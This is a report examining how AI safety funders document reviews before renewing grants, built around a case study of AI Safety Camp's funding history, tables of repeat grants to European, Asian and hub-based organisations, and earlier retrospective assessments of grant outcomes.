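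The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the names of its grantees in Singapore and Israel and the amounts they received, so discretion is not a convincing explanation for why it withholds its reasons for funding them. It also withholds its reasons for groups in Berkeley. Its application rules promise not to share applications or evaluations beyond the people involved in funding decisions without the applicant's permission, though they allow other funders to see an application when assessing the grantee's past work. The missing reasons therefore reflect a general policy, and a private review of the Singapore hub may well exist.

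Discretion is more plausible for mainland China, where a researcher could face questions from the authorities about American money. Coefficient Giving withholds some grants for reasons of this kind. Manifund's rules also keep such cases out of its archive. At launch it advised people with sensitive projects to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or Open Philanthropy instead. One commenter added that a public application is riskier for someone with a rare name because it is easier to find in a search. Asian projects on Manifund are therefore a selected group, and we can infer little from their openness about the grants that most need secrecy.

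But a funder that gave nothing would also have an empty list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund excludes charities from adversarial countries, which it doesn't name. If China is among them, that rule alone could explain why no mainland group appears. The listed grants to the Oxford China Policy Lab fit both explanations, since they neither expose a recipient in China nor send money there.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million through 327 grants over 16 months. The 52 grantees who opted out of public reports received about 12% of that money, if the fund paid them in full. Even if all 52 had lived in Asia, most of the fund's money would still have gone to grants it was willing to list. The fund did not report how many of the 52 grantees cited a risk to their safety and how many just preferred privacy.

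Funders could distinguish between the two explanations without naming anyone by publishing, for each continent, the number of withheld grants and the share for which a second person had read the investigator's assessment. If a region has only one or two such grants, even a count might identify someone, so funders could combine several years or group Asia with another region. If the withheld Asian grants had second readers as often as the published European ones, the case for discretion would be much stronger.

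## AI Safety Camp: one European programme judged repeatedly by several funders

Oliver Habryka recommended three grants to AI Safety Camp between 2019 and 2021, then recommended against another and publicly explained why. Funders seldom explain a refusal. The camp also raised money from private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its organisers paid an outside group to assess it, so several people judged the programme using different evidence.

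The camp lets people new to AI safety try research. They join a small team, work on one project for a few months, and usually write up what they found. Linda Linsefors started the camp in 2018. Remmelt Ellen, who co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands, has helped run it for most of its history.

The early AI Safety Camps included an intensive in-person meeting, which lasted nine days in 2019. The organisers moved the fourth camp online when the pandemic began. The 2025 edition was a three-month online programme that people could combine with a job. The organisers also changed who led the projects. Early teams could expect advice from established researchers, but by 2023 anyone could propose a project, and people with accepted proposals recruited and led their own teams.

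### Three grants and two doubts

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $25,000 for the third camp, near Madrid. Johannes Heidecke, the main organiser of the second camp, wrote in the application that the team sent participants questionnaires straight after each camp and at regular intervals afterwards. He attached the feedback from the first two camps.

Habryka had talked to past participants and heard "broadly good things". He had a good impression of the people involved but didn't know any of the organisers very well. He wasn't sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps, and thought this might be because he was less connected to the European community by then. Grant managers rarely say so plainly in their explanations that distance limited what they knew.

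Habryka was keener on the camp because Europe lacked other opportunities to work on AI safety, but this also made him more nervous. He thought the camp might become the centre of the field in Europe, and that a poor camp could then do lasting damage. Reviews of past camps suggested that personal conflicts had affected many participants badly. Nicole Ross, who worked on another grants programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism, worried that very able people might come away with a low opinion of the field. Habryka recommended the grant because the cost was small compared with the likely benefit, but he wanted a fair bit more contact with the organisers before recommending a renewal.

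He recommended a second grant in the next round, in August 2019, and called it the one he was most uncertain about. He had received little evidence about either of the last two camps and had not looked closely himself. He could see from the camp's website that everyone at the second camp had produced a paper, some code or something similar, but he found no sign that any established researcher had commented on the work. His biggest concern was now that participants got too little feedback and mentoring. In explaining the grant, he didn't mention the closer contact he had wanted.

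The second grant doesn't meet this report's definition of a documented review, because the only results Habryka weighed came from the second camp, which took place before the fund's first grant. The Madrid camp had ended only a few months earlier, though, so few participants could have published anything by then. Waiting a year would have produced better evidence, but it might have left the organisers without money for the next camp.

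The Long-Term Future Fund gave $85,000 in spring 2021, more than three times the first grant. Habryka quoted both of his 2019 explanations at length, including his doubts. He spent extra time on this application because the fund had become the camp's "most central and reliable funder". He looked for new evidence by sending a survey to some past participants and talking to alumni who had since done promising work.

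Some alumni reported very large benefits, and none had noticed substantial harm, which eased his earlier worry about conflict. When asked, all of them said the camp had been, at worst, slightly less valuable than what they would have done otherwise. But he wrote that his concern about mentoring "still seems well-placed" and that, as far as he could tell, the camp's mentoring had not improved much. He recommended the grant anyway because he had come to think that newcomers needed more events of this kind and that few others existed.

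This published review is fairly good. Habryka returned to specific doubts, reported that one still held, and explained why he was funding the camp anyway. Surveying people by email also avoids much of the problem he described in 2019, since it takes no longer to email someone in Madrid than someone in Berkeley. But he didn't report how many people he surveyed or how many answered, and alumni who have gone on to do promising work are likely to speak well of a programme that helped them start.

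The fund also paid for at least one participant, David Reber, who planned to do his project at the camp. Evan Hubinger recommended his $3,273 grant in the same round. The fund gave the camp another $72,500 in 2022, but by then it explained its grants much more briefly.

### The shortfall before the tenth camp

Some of the camp's later funding came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The organisers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it, and in June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff. Their operations coordinator left. Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth camp as volunteers.

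In January 2024, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) asked the public for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. (Ellen posts under his first name.) They wrote that the ninth camp had started well, with 130 participants in 26 projects, but that they could not afford to work unpaid again. They needed at least $28,000 for a minimal tenth camp and had offers of $7,000 on Manifund. They had also received €5,000 from a private donor, Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant from Apollo Research, which tests AI models.

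Neither the Long-Term Future Fund nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the camp money, but the organisers said the same person had evaluated it for both. This makes the two decisions weaker evidence against the camp. The evaluator told the organisers that he was too busy to look closely and probably wasn't very interested in most of the projects. Open Philanthropy had turned down a brief request in early 2023 to replace the FTX money. Ellen said the organisers had not applied to its regular programmes because the camp did not fit them, as it had no university behind it and did not select for people who already looked exceptional. He also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped.

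Habryka gave his reasons in a comment that another user copied into the discussion of the appeal by Remmelt and Linsefors. He had evaluated the camp's plans (for the 2023 edition, he thought) for the Long-Term Future Fund, mostly by looking at the prospective project leads and their teams. Almost none of the projects excited him. He considered funding only the ones he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against funding the application at all. He still felt good about the fund's earlier grants, but the project leads now seemed much worse to him than in past years, and he did not think the results of earlier camps reliably predicted how the new ones would do.

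His argument is reasonable if the programme has changed. It also fits the doubts about mentoring he raised in 2019 and 2021, since a camp led by less experienced people seems likely to have more trouble with mentoring. But he was now judging the camp by its plans, whereas in 2021 he had asked people what they got out of it. The two methods can give different answers for a training programme, because someone may learn a lot from a project that produces nothing useful.

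Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, made a broader case against the camp in the same discussion. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining. He argued that MATS, the research training programme, had become more prestigious and probably attracted the best applicants. Nearly all the papers the organisers listed dated from 2021 or earlier, and he found only two later ones, neither at a top conference. He also doubted the judgement of Ellen, who had been promoting arguments that advanced AI can never be made safe. Kwa considered these arguments almost certainly worthless.

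Linsefors replied that the camp was for people MATS missed. She argued that MATS could take only a few people and that its selection could not be perfect, since some people attended the camp before getting into MATS. The list of papers covered only work done at the camp, and she thought most of the benefit came from what participants learned and did afterwards. On Ellen's views, she explained that the two organisers accepted projects separately and that most projects were in her half of the programme. Ellen added that they had never tried to maximise publications.

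Bushnaq pointed out that the list contained only eight papers, too few to establish a decline. He had looked briefly at the ninth camp's projects, and they didn't seem worse than those from his own year, 2022, which established researchers had proposed. This contradicts Habryka's impression, but neither published a comparison. A few researchers could have tested this more fairly in an afternoon by rating a sample of ten proposals from each year with the names and dates removed.

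In a later discussion about the eleventh camp, Habryka said he did not support it mainly because he had lost confidence in Ellen. He had also heard from many people close to the camp that it had got worse. Linsefors replied that Ellen had so far accepted no project that she herself would have rejected, and asked for details. Bushnaq, who knew the camp well, had not heard such complaints. Personal networks influenced this refusal, as they had many of the fund's grants. The organisers could not easily answer criticism from people they couldn't identify.

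### What Arb Research found

The organisers paid Arb Research, a small research consultancy, $10,000 for an outside assessment. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024) estimated how many participants had become researchers but would not have joined the field without the camp. The full version appeared the day before the organisers' January 2024 appeal, which used the result to quote a cost of $12,000–30,000 for each new AI safety researcher.

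Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in the community, so Arb was not a neutral outsider. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, led the work, but the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Ellen himself advised readers to be somewhat sceptical of the result.

Holton surveyed participants from every camp and got 24 replies, from about 10% of participants. Four respondents, including Leech, said the camp had been pivotal in starting their safety research, although the assessment elsewhere gives the number as five. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such surveys, so Holton also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all of which took place online.

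Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Some already had research experience in related fields and might well have changed careers anyway. Holton excluded them, which left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. He estimated the true rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. With a sample this small, sampling error alone would allow a rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

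He then divided the organisers' proposed annual budgets, $60,000 to $300,000, by the number of new researchers he expected from 100 participants. The first two rows of the table show his results. The last row applies the same calculation to his lowest survey figure, which assumes the camp had no effect on the careers of people who didn't reply.

| Share who become new researchers | Cost each, $60,000 budget | Cost each, $300,000 budget |
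|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | about $37,000 | about $187,000 |

The organisers' range leaves out the lowest and highest of Holton's four cost estimates. The estimates are also forecasts based on planned spending, not what the camp had spent on the people in the sample. For comparison, Holton calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid people training themselves in AI safety an average of $53,000 a year. He tentatively concluded that creating new researchers through the camp was slightly more valuable than funding a typical project.

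He considered what participants would have done anyway more carefully than the funders had in anything they published about the camp, but his conclusions still depended on his reading of 21 careers. He had no comparison group, although the camp, like WhiteBox, could have supplied one from its rejected applicants. By 2022 the camp was receiving more than 200 applications a year.

Holton and Yagudin did not try to judge the quality of the research. They also assumed that the camp did no harm to participants or the field, so they did not test the risk that had worried Habryka most in 2019. Very few survey respondents described bad experiences, but the people who disliked a camp most may not answer its surveys.

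Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to comparing the cost of producing a new researcher with a year's pay for an existing one, because the field has to produce researchers before it can employ them. He thought good mentors were scarcer than money, and noted that several researchers had attended both programmes, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Jan Kulveit, whose summer school the Long-Term Future Fund had supported in 2018, argued that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be assessed as one programme. Leech replied that the main estimate used only the online camps, and agreed that it probably didn't apply to the others.

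Kulveit's objection also applies to the newer online camps. The 101 people in Holton's assessment attended between 2020 and 2022, before the change in format that put Habryka off. Holton's view that those camps produced new researchers cheaply is therefore compatible with Habryka's view that the next ones would be worse. Habryka mentioned the assessment only to say he was uncomfortable relying on past results in the way it seemed to. None of the funders who discussed the camp in these exchanges said the assessment had changed a decision.

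### Private donors and a new panel

The organisers raised enough for a tenth camp. According to AI Safety Camp's later appeal for the eleventh, they collected $65,500 on Manifund, after persuading its staff to extend the deadline by two weeks, and $7,500 from other private donors. Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $30,000, but the fund's main panel gave nothing. As the organisers reported it, neither of the two pieces of feedback they received criticised the camp's results. One was enthusiastic, and the other was that the fund had about 100 projects to consider and money was tight.

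To save money, AI Safety Camp restricted stipends to people in low-income countries. Applications still rose by 65%, to 405. In a final report to Manifund's donors, Ellen said that the camp had gone ahead as planned and linked to the projects' outputs.

In January 2025 the organisers appealed for funding again, with options ranging from $15,000 to support ten projects up to $300,000 for a full camp with stipends. *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025) publicised the appeal, and a reader asked whether the stipends were worth their cost and what participants would have been doing otherwise. Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76% of the full budget. The stipends matter for Arb's estimate too, because they are the main reason the $300,000 camp costs five times as much as the $60,000 one, and nobody had measured whether paying participants produced more researchers.

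Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, made a small donation to reward people with a good record. He said he had no first-hand knowledge of the camp and relied mostly on what he had read online. He was puzzled that other donors weren't keener, and wondered whether quality had fallen, as Habryka claimed, or whether the organisers had become worse at raising money. He was also wary of Ellen's projects to stop or pause AI development. Linsefors was stepping back from organising, and Chen suspected a vicious circle in which organisers leave for lack of money and donors hesitate because the organisers have left.

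In his reply, Ellen said he considered the third and fourth camps the weakest. He had been burnt out during the third, which the team ran across the rooms of a Spanish hotel, and the fourth had moved online in a hurry. The Long-Term Future Fund gave its $85,000 the following year. Ellen argued that both camps had run on very little money, and that organisers can plan better camps when they know they will be paid.

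But one project from the third camp, on modelling cooperation, later raised $240,000 from other funders. By the organisers' count, projects that began at the camp had raised about $1.4 million by 2025. Nearly two thirds of that went to two projects from later camps. One from the eighth camp, on rules for high-risk AI, raised $594,000, and one from the seventh, which appears to be Ellen's own work on whether advanced AI can be controlled, raised $305,000. These two raised the most, but they are weak evidence of how a typical project did. The money also reflects what other funders thought of the projects and doesn't show that the research was good.

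About half of the $1.4 million came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main panel had given the tenth camp nothing. In 2025 a new panel recommended $200,000 for the camp itself, all of it from the Freedom Track. Of that, $90,000 didn't depend on other donors, which was more than the camp had said it needed to pay three organisers and run 35 projects. The recommenders' reasons weren't published. They may have been impressed by the tenth camp, or they may have liked the projects on slowing AI down that had put off Chen, so the larger grant doesn't prove that the camp had improved.

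Over these six years, new evidence about participants clearly informed only one published funding decision, in 2021, when Habryka renewed the grant even though his main concern remained. The most detailed evaluation came later. The organisers paid for it, and its clearest use was in their fundraising. Funders may have relied on it privately, though they may also have had good reason not to, given who paid for it and which camps it covered.

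The camp is an unusual grantee because its organisers publish their budgets and argue with critics under their own names. A quieter programme that lost its funding in 2023 would probably have left no comparable record. The case also can't show whether being in Europe hurt the camp. Habryka funded it in 2019, even though he knew less about it because he was far away. When he later recommended against funding it, he objected first to the projects and then to an organiser, so a camp in Berkeley with the same leaders and proposals might also have been refused.

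## How often repeat grants followed a documented review

The Long-Term Future Fund published a review of AI Safety Camp's earlier work when it gave the camp $85,000 in 2021. Two larger funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made 24 repeat grants worth about $14.4 million to 12 sampled grantees in continental Europe and Asia. When making these repeat grants, neither funder published an assessment of what the earlier money had achieved or said that it had made one.

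### The sample

Nine of the grantees come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's online list of recommendations, which covers 2019 to 2026. To qualify, a grantee had to have received grants in at least two rounds, work on AI safety or something close to it, and be clearly based in continental Europe or Asia. The last condition ruled out AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research, which work on European AI rules and appear in four rounds, because the list doesn't include their staff's locations. Including them would have added three repeat grants with the same grade.

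The three Open Philanthropy grantees came from a search of its grant pages that did not cover its whole database, so it probably missed others. The sample also excludes the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, and therefore some repeat grants to the same organisations. For example, ALTER has also received more than $150,000 from EA Funds, according to EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

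Grants from the same round or announcement count as one grant, and the amounts include matching pledges. The count omits a February 2024 grant to FABRIC, which runs the ESPR summer camp, because Open Philanthropy mentions it in a later entry without giving an amount or other details.

| Grantee | Country | Funder | First grant | Repeat grants | Review before the repeat grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
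| Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS) | Czech Republic | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Early 2022: $425,000 | Late 2023: $58,000; 2024: $64,000; 2025: $706,000; 2026: $1,580,000 | None on record (4) |
| Simon Institute | Switzerland | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Early 2022: $381,000 | 2024: $364,000; 2025: $400,000; 2026: $281,000 | None on record (3) |
| ALTER | Israel | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Early 2022: $400,000 | Late 2023: $23,000; 2025: $82,000 | None on record (2) |
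| SaferAI | France | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Late 2022: $214,000 | 2024: $95,000; 2025: $311,000 | None on record (2) |
| Legal Safety Lab | Netherlands | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024: $29,000 | 2025: $101,000; 2026: $771,000 | None on record (2) |
| AI Safety Camp | Organisers in Europe | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Late 2021: $130,000 | 2025: $200,000; 2026: $255,000 | None on record (2) |
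| French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) | France | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024: $48,000 | 2026: $198,000 | None on record (1) |
| Langsikt | Norway | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Early 2023: $325,000 | 2024: $199,000 | None on record (1) |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Singapore | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025: $336,000 | 2026: $970,000 | None on record (1) |
| ESPR, later FABRIC | Czech Republic | Open Philanthropy | 2016: $120,000 | 2017: $340,000; 2019: $510,000; 2022: $4,715,000; after February 2024: $582,000 | None on record (4) |
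| Talos Network | Germany and Belgium | Open Philanthropy | July 2024: $662,378 | Later: $1,493,840 | None on record (1) |
| Florian Tramèr, ETH Zürich | Switzerland | Open Philanthropy | 2024: $25,000 (probably the earlier) | September 2024: $130,000 | None on record (1) |
| **Total** | | | | **24 repeat grants** | **Published: 0. Reported: 0. None on record: 24** |

European grantees received 21 of the 24 repeat grants, and Asian groups received three. The 24 results are weak evidence because they aren't independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the same kind of line for every grant, so the result for one of its 18 grants predicts the other 17. Open Philanthropy's entries vary a little more, but most follow a short standard format. The count reflects what two funders choose to publish and can't be used to estimate a rate across the field.

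Two of the amounts for late 2023 also need correcting before they can be used to infer how the grantees were judged. That year Jaan Tallinn gave money through a second process, Lightspeed Grants, which had its own evaluators and paid in two instalments. The website's list includes only the second instalment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 announcement gives the full sums, which are $339,900 for ALTER (listed as $23,000) and $243,500 for ACS (listed as $58,000). ALTER's funding from Tallinn therefore fell only slightly between 2022 and 2023, and the steep drop came later. The announcement also includes $325,800 for a "Campos Safer AI Project", which is probably SaferAI and isn't on the list. If Tallinn, rather than the fund, counts as the funder, this would be one more repeat grant.

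### Grading the Talos Network

The Talos Network, which prepares people for careers in European AI policy, counts as a European grantee. It holds a week-long policymaking summit in Brussels, and it was a gUG, a German type of charitable company, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported it in 2024.

Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network General Support* records a grant of $662,378. Good Ventures, which pays out some of Open Philanthropy's grants, later posted two more totalling $1,493,840 and noted that they followed support from July 2024, apparently the $662,378. The two later grants count as one repeat grant because they share an announcement. The money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't affect the row because it came from a different funder.

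The row gets the lowest grade. The announcement's three sentences give the amount and purpose ("general support"), describe what Talos does, mention the July 2024 grant, and name the focus area. They don't evaluate what the first $662,378 paid for, which "review published" would require, or state that anyone at Open Philanthropy looked into it, which "review reported" would require.

Open Philanthropy's repeat grant to Talos would have received the middle grade if the write-up had included a sentence such as "We looked at where the 2024 fellows now work", and the top grade if it had also given a figure and a judgement. The information for such a sentence probably existed. In an application on Manifund, Talos reported 66 graduates, some of them now working at the EU AI Office or in senior roles at Brussels think tanks. Open Philanthropy may well have had better figures.

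A grantee's own report doesn't count as a review. At the end of 2023, ALTER published an update on its finances and work, including a list of well over 100 people interested in mathematical approaches to AI alignment. The update doesn't show whether, or how closely, a recommender read it before deciding on the 2025 grant.

### Repeat grants in the main hubs

The second table applies the same rule to seven well-known organisations in main hubs such as London and Berkeley, five supported by Open Philanthropy and two by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Their grades are no better, so the funders were not silent only about distant grantees.

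| Grantee | Hub | Funder | Repeat grants | Review on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) | London | Open Philanthropy | July 2024: $739,105; March 2025: $1,647,005 | None (2) |
| ERA, a research fellowship | Cambridge | Open Philanthropy | January 2023: $822,620; April 2024: $767,585; later: $2,344,072 | None (3) |
| ARENA, a training programme | London | Open Philanthropy | July 2024: $318,272; later: $1,037,061 | None (2) |
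| MATS | Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | May 2024: $2,381,609 | None (1) |
| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | Open Philanthropy | After April 2023: $1,866,559 | None (1) |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Six, late 2021 to 2026: $5,352,000 | None (6) |
| Apollo Research | London | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024: $251,000; 2026: $315,000 | None (2) |
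| **Total** | | | **17 repeat grants** | **Published: 0. Reported: 0. None: 17** |

These 17 grants total about $17.8 million, more than the total for the 24 in Europe and Asia. Like the Talos announcement, Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) gives an amount, describes the organisation, and notes that the grant follows earlier support. The latest ERA entry and the MATS entry do the same. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risks Alliance* reproduces a slightly fuller text for ERA's 2023 grant, which explains that the fellowship had run under another name the year before, but not how it had gone. The texts for ERA's 2024 grant and ARENA's first repeat grant don't mention results either.

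Distance therefore doesn't explain the missing reviews in this sample. But the comparison covers only what the funders published. Staff who share an office building with a grantee, or meet its graduates at conferences, may know far more about it when they renew its grant, and neither table would include that knowledge.

Open Philanthropy gave both the Center for AI Safety and FABRIC an "exit grant", a final payment to keep an organisation running for about a year while it looks for other money. Neither grant entry explains why Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding the organisation. It might have been disappointed by the results, changed its strategy, or concluded that others would pay, and a donor thinking of replacing the money can't tell which. FABRIC's exit grant of $582,000 was meant to last about a year. At that rate, its $4,715,000 grant from 2022 would have lasted about eight years,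 so either the programme had shrunk a great deal or much of the 2022 grant paid for something else, such as the residency in London.

### Limits of the count

Many of the 41 repeat grants in the two tables probably followed a private review. Coefficient Giving's policy, in some form since at least 2018, is to look into progress before each renewal. If that policy alone were enough for the middle grade, four or five of the six Open Philanthropy repeat grants in the sample would move up. The exceptions are the 2017 grant to ESPR, which came before the policy, and possibly Tramèr's benchmark grant, which came through a call for proposals and so may not have counted as a renewal. All nine Open Philanthropy grants in the hubs would also move up, provided the policy already applied in 2023. Grades would then differ between the two funders but hardly at all between regions.

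Under this grading, a general policy doesn't count as evidence of a review, because it only describes what staff are supposed to do. It can't show that someone checked on Talos's fellows before the second payment, or how thoroughly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no equivalent policy, though some of its recommenders may assess earlier grants in private notes. The count excludes recommenders' blog posts because a judgement on ACS or SaferAI in one of them, though useful to other donors, would represent one panel member and not the fund.

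A more serious problem is that the sample contains only grantees that got more money. The reviews that mattered most may have ended in refusal, leaving no repeat grant to grade. Oliver Habryka's public explanation for turning down AI Safety Camp is one such review. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list also has European groups that appear only once, such as the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands ($44,000 in early 2022) and Pour Demain in Switzerland ($70,000 in 2024). They may have applied again and failed, found other funders, or never reapplied.

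A funder can publish those numbers without embarrassing anyone much. The European AI Fund, which supports public interest groups and is outside the sample, assessed proposals from 24 existing grantees, renewed 14 and ended its support for the other ten, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*. A list of repeat grants would show only the 14. That statement alone wouldn't earn the fund the middle grade, since a proposal may contain little about what the last grant achieved. But it does show that renewal was far from automatic, which neither of the larger funders' lists can show.

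The number of repeat grants also depends on how long each grant lasts. Four panels at the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a total of $1,426,000 for the Simon Institute between 2022 and 2026, which involved three repeat decisions. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a similar amount, $1,461,194, in a single two-year grant, which involved no repeat decisions.

Much of the increase between a grantee's first and second grants could come from growth in the funder's budget, so a larger second grant does not by itself show that the first went well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round and $63.64 million from the main round of 2026, an increase of 82%. Total funding for its nine grantees in the sample grew at roughly the same rate over that period, rising 90% from $2.14 million to $4.06 million. Talos's second award was 2.3 times its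 first, and Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled between 2024 and 2025.

A growing budget can't explain the differences between grantees, though. The Legal Safety Lab's grant rose more than sevenfold in 2026, while the Simon Institute's fell by 30% and ALTER and SaferAI received nothing. The panel presumably had reasons for these differences, but the public list labels both grants only "general support".

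## What the retrospectives measured and concluded

Neither of the larger funders published a review with its repeat grants, so later assessments are the best public evidence of how earlier grants turned out. They are fairly favourable to the funders. But none compared grantees in Europe or Asia with those in the main hubs, and as designed they would probably have missed any difference.

### Searching for the results of old grants

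In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere looked up the outcomes of the grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019. He did this in 2021, when every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grant. He consulted few other people, partly to save time and partly to see how much an outsider could find out alone.

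Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund that year, suggested the project. Sempere wasn't a complete outsider, since he had received a grant from the fund in 2020, too late to be included in his review. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
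| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%. If the top two ratings in the table count as success, 48% of the grants succeeded, representing 41% of the money. Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the share of successful grants to 65%. If all six had succeeded, the share would be 74% of all the grants. These six account for more than a third of the money, so the overall result depends heavily on what happened to them.

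How to interpret the ratings also depends on what Sempere meant by "expected". He told a reader that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's published reasons or something similarly valuable. A modest project can meet that standard more easily than an ambitious one. A workshop nearly meets it just by taking place, and he found that grants for workshops and conferences had generally delivered. A researcher who solved half of a hard problem might get a lower rating for more valuable work.

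The ratings also can't show whether hits-based giving worked, because they have no category for an enormous success. One reader noted that a single grant could have produced 99% of the total value and the table wouldn't show it. The success rate disappointed Sempere at first, but he then thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Another reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund was too cautious.

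Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seem to have achieved significantly more than the others. This supports the managers' habit of looking for a track record. That habit also favours people who can afford to work unpaid until they have one, as Sempere hinted when he wrote that this route into funding has tradeoffs.

### The Moscow grant and the problem of missing traces

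Sempere published only two of his ratings. He kept the others private because a bad public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he thought some of his judgements might be wrong. He showed the full list to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful. The two rounds also included the careers workshop in Zürich, Jan Kulveit's summer school and AI Safety Camp's event near Madrid. Readers can't tell how he rated these, or whether they were among the five he left out.

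One published rating is for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and received $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when the fund made the grant, and the nine he released over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere could find these view counts in a few minutes. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but noted that nobody knew whether the videos produced researchers or donors.

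The other is for Kocherga, the community centre in Moscow that Oliver Habryka had found hard to judge because of the language. Sempere had the same difficulty, so he wrote to the organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who said the grant had kept the centre going until 2020, when it became financially independent. The centre had since moved its events to Zoom and was running 8–12 a week, with around 100–120 registrations. Sempere thought the case for the centre was much the same as before the grant, and rated the $50,000 "as successful as expected".

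This rating is reasonable but rests mostly on the grantee's own account. The centre was already attracting about 100 people a week in 2019, so the money seems to have sustained it more than expanded it, although keeping a community together through a pandemic takes some skill. If the grant kept the centre alive, the centre was less secure than Habryka implied when he described it as financially self-sustaining. The published assessment also doesn't answer his main question, which was whether the grant would help people and ideas move from Russia to the English-speaking world.

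Kocherga could easily have ended up among the grants with very little information if Matyuhin hadn't replied. Its website was in Russian, though it had posted a retrospective in English on LessWrong. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public results as a sign of failure, but after following up with some grantees, he found that several projects had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess.

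Grantees anywhere can leave few traces, but a brief search in English is likely to miss more of the work done in other languages. Suppose a fund supports ten projects in English and ten in Polish, and six of each succeed. A reviewer finds five of the successes in English but only three in Polish. If the reviewer counts the rest as failures, the success rate will appear to be 50% for the English projects and 30% for the Polish ones, when it is 60% for both. Sempere avoided this mistake by putting the missing cases in their own category. A funder who spends ten minutes searching for an applicant's past work before a renewal may still make it.

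The fund had also changed a lot by the time he reviewed it, and it kept changing. In 2020 it funded 34 of 211 applications, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a retrospective by its former chair, Asya Bergal. In the year to March 2023 it funded 263 of 878. Results from 23 early grants, many of which Habryka had explained at length, may not apply to the hundreds of faster decisions that followed.

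### Surveys of people already in the field

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire about what had influenced their careers, and 217 did, most likely spending around three hours each. Most of them worked, or were interested in working, on what Open Philanthropy called longtermist priorities, which in practice mainly meant reducing catastrophic risks from AI and pandemics, or recruiting others to do so.

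The funder chose these people with help from advisers in each field, some of whom worked for organisations that the survey asked about. It wanted people whose careers looked especially valuable and who had become promising, or come to its attention, since about mid-2017. Claire Zabel managed the project and made some of the final choices about whom to invite. She also led the funder's grantmaking in this area and had investigated its 2019 grant to the European summer camp ESPR.

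Respondents first listed the four factors that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then rated 34 organisations, authors, websites and types of group. The funder scored "slightly helped" as 1 point, "helped" as 3 and "helped a lot" as 10, with matching negative scores for harm. It also calculated a version that gave more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable.

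*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes its 217 respondents by field and university but not by country. Of these, 61% had studied or were studying at one of 15 top-ranked universities. The closest result to a regional one is for local and university effective altruism groups. Respondents mentioned 66 groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard earned 44% of all the points for groups, or 53% in the weighted version. All of these except Harvard's are in a main hub. Rose warned that the four had existed for longer than many of the others, which gave them more time to influence people.

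The figures also reflect whom the advisers knew. If a group in Warsaw had helped ten talented people whom none of the advisers had heard of, the survey would have recorded none of that help. The weights might add to this problem, since people the advisers knew little about tended to get low weights. Open Philanthropy checked for this by leaving out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights. Its main results barely changed, but that check can't correct for people who were never invited.

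Rose reports that, on the measure based on people's biggest influences, direct contact with particular individuals received about 30% of the credit, twice as much as books, blogs and other writing. This suggests that distance matters for grantees' careers as well as for their chances of a grant, since a student in Toulouse can read the same blog as a student in Oxford but is less likely to meet its author.

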